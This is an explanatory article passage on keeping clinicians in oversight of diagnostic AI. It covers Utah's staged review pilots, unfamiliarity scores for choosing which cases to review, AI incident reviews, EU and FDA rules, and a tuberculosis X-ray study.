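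The main argument against having clinicians make a diagnosis before they see the program's answer is that showing the answer first saves time. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. That is sensible for most women, but it also means radiologists spend less time on cancers that the AI mistakenly tags as normal. A clinic could reasonably require an independent diagnosis only when the stakes are high or the patient is unlike those in the program's training data.

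Neither breast-screening system is known to diagnose by resemblance, and neither result separates typical cancers from unusual ones.

### What to show besides a probability

Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026) complain in their opinion paper *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging* that physicians seldom learn how reliable an AI's output is for the case in front of them. A prototype or exemplar system could easily show them how far away the nearest stored case is and how many cases support the diagnosis, because it has already computed the distances.

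Two of the patients in the earlier two-number example would stand out on such a display. For the patient at (1, 10), the classifier's answer alone is "B, 99.997%". The display would also show that the nearest stored case is 7 units away, whereas every stored case is within 2.6 units of its nearest neighbour. The atypical B patient at (1, 2.5) has a B case half a unit away, but the next B case is 3.9 units away, so the diagnosis depends on one earlier patient. The display would not help with the look-alike patient at (0.5, 0.2), who is close to two stored cases of A.

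Clinicians can't interpret a raw distance between lists of 320 numbers, so the program should convert it to a rank, such as "farther from any stored case than 98% of past patients". It should also count patients rather than photographs and show how many hospitals those patients came from, since five stored cases from one laboratory may look alike because of the stain.

Displaying a distance may not help much on its own, since similar cases and heat maps did little to help clinicians reject wrong advice. The distance will probably help more if the hospital ties an action to it, such as a biopsy or a genetic test whenever its rank passes 98%.

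### Where refused patients go

When the program refuses a case, the case should go to a named person or clinic within a set time, and whoever receives it should be able to gather evidence that the program did not have. Utah requires its pilot programs to stop and hand over any case outside their limits. Patients can also ask for a physician at any hour at no extra charge. The Utah Office of AI Policy writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer patients, which matters because every referral takes up physician time that the company must provide.

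The Utah route is a remote consultation, in which a physician can ask about symptoms and past treatment but can't take a biopsy or feel a lump. That may not be enough for an unusual skin disease, because expert dermatologists did poorly at recognising diseases the classifier hadn't been trained on from photographs. The next step is an in-person appointment, and the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, according to company figures in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Eleven of the state's counties have no dermatologist.

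Needless refusals make the queue for the specialist longer. The lenient detector in the earlier example flagged 114 of 1,000 patients, 98 of them needlessly. At 20 minutes each, the 114 appointments would take 38 hours. A clinic should calculate this time before choosing a threshold, because a threshold that flags more patients than the specialist can see promptly will delay the 16 who were correctly flagged.

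### Oversight that loosens with volume

Utah's acne pilot relaxes its review in stages, because reviewing every patient forever would remove much of the reason for using the program. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the stages. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a sample of at least 10% each month (some early reports described a weekly sample), along with every case that involves a referral or a side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

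This is a good way to find common faults, but it says little about rare patients. If a condition affects a share p of the people who use the app, the chance that at least one of the first n patients has it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How common the condition is | Chance of a case in the first 100 | In the first 500 | In the first 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39% | 95% |
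| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not appear before physicians start reviewing only a sample of cases. The agreement target doesn't help either, because a program that misdiagnosed every patient with this condition could still agree with physicians 99.9% of the time. If the condition looks like acne in a photograph, the reviewing physicians may also agree with the wrong diagnosis.

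The pilot's defenders have some good replies. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A random sample of that size would include about ten patients with a one-in-1,000 condition, although a sample chosen for clear examples of acne might include none. The drugs are mild, and the usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients also check in weekly, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. That may be the pilot's best protection for patients with rare conditions, because a failed treatment provides evidence that the photograph didn't. After a severe adverse event, the whole system must also return to full physician review.

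Utah has corrected a similar weakness in another pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally reduce its review after 250 prescriptions in total, when a group of drugs that made up 2% of prescriptions would have had about five reviews. Each group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before Doctronic can reduce its review of that group. Developers of diagnostic programs could set similar minimums for age groups, skin tones or forms of a disease, but only for groups that someone has thought to list.

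### Choosing whom to review by unfamiliarity

An unfamiliarity score can direct reviews towards patients whom nobody has thought to list. Suppose physicians have time to review B patients a month. Write eᵢ for the chance that the program is wrong about patient i, and πᵢ for the chance that a physician reviews that patient. If reviewers recognise the errors they see, the expected number they find is

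F = Σ πᵢeᵢ, where Σ πᵢ = B

Shifting a small amount of review probability, δ, from patient j to patient i changes F by δ(eᵢ − eⱼ), so F rises whenever the program is more likely to be wrong about patient i than about patient j. F is therefore highest when physicians review patients in order, from most to least likely to be misdiagnosed, until they run out of time. Nobody knows eᵢ, but physicians can rank patients by the unfamiliarity score instead, as long as errors become more common as the score rises.

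Reviewing only patients with high scores would be a mistake, because the look-alikes have low scores and would never be reviewed. Some patients must still be chosen for review at random.

In a hypothetical month, the program diagnoses 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have high unfamiliarity scores. It misdiagnoses 25% of those 50 and 1% of the other 950, for a total of 22 errors. Physicians can review 100 of the 1,000 patients.

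| Plan | Unfamiliar patients reviewed | Familiar patients reviewed | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 5 | 95 | 2.2 |
| All unfamiliar patients, plus a random sample of the rest | 50 | 50 | 13 |

Reviewers find about six times as many errors under the second plan for the same amount of work. They find fewer among familiar patients (0.5 a month instead of about 1), so look-alikes are slightly worse off. The hospital can still estimate the total because the random sample covers one in 19 familiar patients, so each error found in it represents about 19.

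The second plan is also fairly safe if high scores turn out to have no connection with errors, because both plans would then find 2.2 errors on average. It does worse only if errors are concentrated among patients with low scores, which could happen with networks trained to hide differences between hospitals.

For serious diseases, when a review happens matters as much as which patients are reviewed, since a check at the end of the month may come too late. A better version of Utah's stages would relax review as the number of patients grows, but only for familiar patients. A physician would still approve treatment in advance for every unfamiliar patient, regardless of how many patients came before.

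### Reviewing the misses

When a miss comes to light, someone has to find out how it happened. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose adapting the conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Staff report the event and preserve the evidence, including what went into the AI, what came out, who used it and which version was running. A panel of clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists then classifies the event in four steps:

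Trigger → Mechanism → Clinical pathway → Corrective action

The earlier case of the unpigmented melanoma, photographed beside a calibration chart, would fit this scheme. The trigger is the chart next to an atypical lesion. The mechanism is a learned part that counts charts as evidence of a mole. The clinical pathway is that the clinic records a mole and nobody removes the cancer. The corrective action might be to disable that part and crop charts out of photographs, with a named person responsible and a date for checking that the fix worked.

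For an exemplar system, the evidence file also needs to include a copy of the gallery as it stood that day, because adding a case later could change the answer that the same version of the software gives for the same photograph. Once the patient's diagnosis is confirmed, the hospital can add the case to the gallery.

The evidence for the proposal is slight so far. Mui and colleagues tried the classification on five invented cases in which language models gave bad advice about drugs, such as to refill a weekly arthritis medicine as a daily one. Two reviewers, apparently both from that team, agreed on all 20 classifications. None of the cases involved a missed diagnosis, and no hospital has yet tested whether the reviews prevent repeated errors.

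The larger difficulty is that a review starts only when someone notices a problem. If the clinician and the program made the same mistake about an atypical patient, it may go unnoticed for months. Hospitals could automatically review the case of any patient whose diagnosis changes within, say, a year. They would have to follow up patients for that long, including those who moved to another hospital. Rahmim and colleagues also note that most health systems can't yet detect when an AI tool's performance is declining.

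### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats diagnostic software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The article leaves the method open, so it does not specifically require an unfamiliarity score or an independent first diagnosis.

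The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but Article 14 did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. It was originally due to apply to them on August 2, 2027, and EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone that date to August 2028.

In the United States, a 2016 federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images or signals. A program that diagnoses from photographs or brain recordings is therefore generally not exempt, however well it displays its matches, but one that works from a written list of findings may be. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance explains the agency's view of the law and is not binding.

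The FDA has no general rule that a clinician must approve every result from a medical device. In 2018 it authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Utah's agreements relax only state rules and leave the FDA's authority unchanged.

### Where specialists are scarce

Each of these arrangements takes clinicians' time, which is scarce in some clinics. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. But HealthDay quotes John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, as doubting that AI tools can meet the standards they would need to practise medicine on their own.

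A tuberculosis study in county and township clinics in Yichang, China, shows that review can cancel the benefit of an AI system. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* compared several ways of combining the system with radiologists, using 93,319 past X-rays, including those of 273 patients with the disease.

| Arrangement | X-rays radiologists read | Patients with tuberculosis found | People flagged |
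|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 93,319 | 70 | 679 |
| AI alone | 0 | 229 | 13,515 |
| Both must agree | 93,319 | 70 | 638 |
| Radiologists read only what the AI flags | 13,515 | 70 to 229 | 638 to 13,515 |

Requiring the AI and the radiologists to agree would have missed 159 tuberculosis patients whom the AI found. The radiologists found nobody whom the AI missed. If radiologists review the AI's flags, the result depends entirely on whether they accept them, and they have only the same X-ray to go on. A sputum test would add new information, but only one in 59 flagged people had tuberculosis, so confirming the 229 cases would take more than 13,000 tests.

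More skilled reviewers might have changed the result. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, a different AI system at a balanced setting did about as well as ten highly experienced radiologists. The case for relying on a program is therefore strongest where the available readers are least skilled or where there are none.

The Yichang figures cover only the disease the AI was built to detect. If radiologists read only the flagged X-rays, they would miss any lung cancer among the other 79,804. The second study sensibly paired its tuberculosis detector with another program that flags any abnormal X-ray. A clinic without a radiologist could also send a small random sample of the unflagged X-rays to a larger hospital, which would have to read about 800 for a 1% sample.
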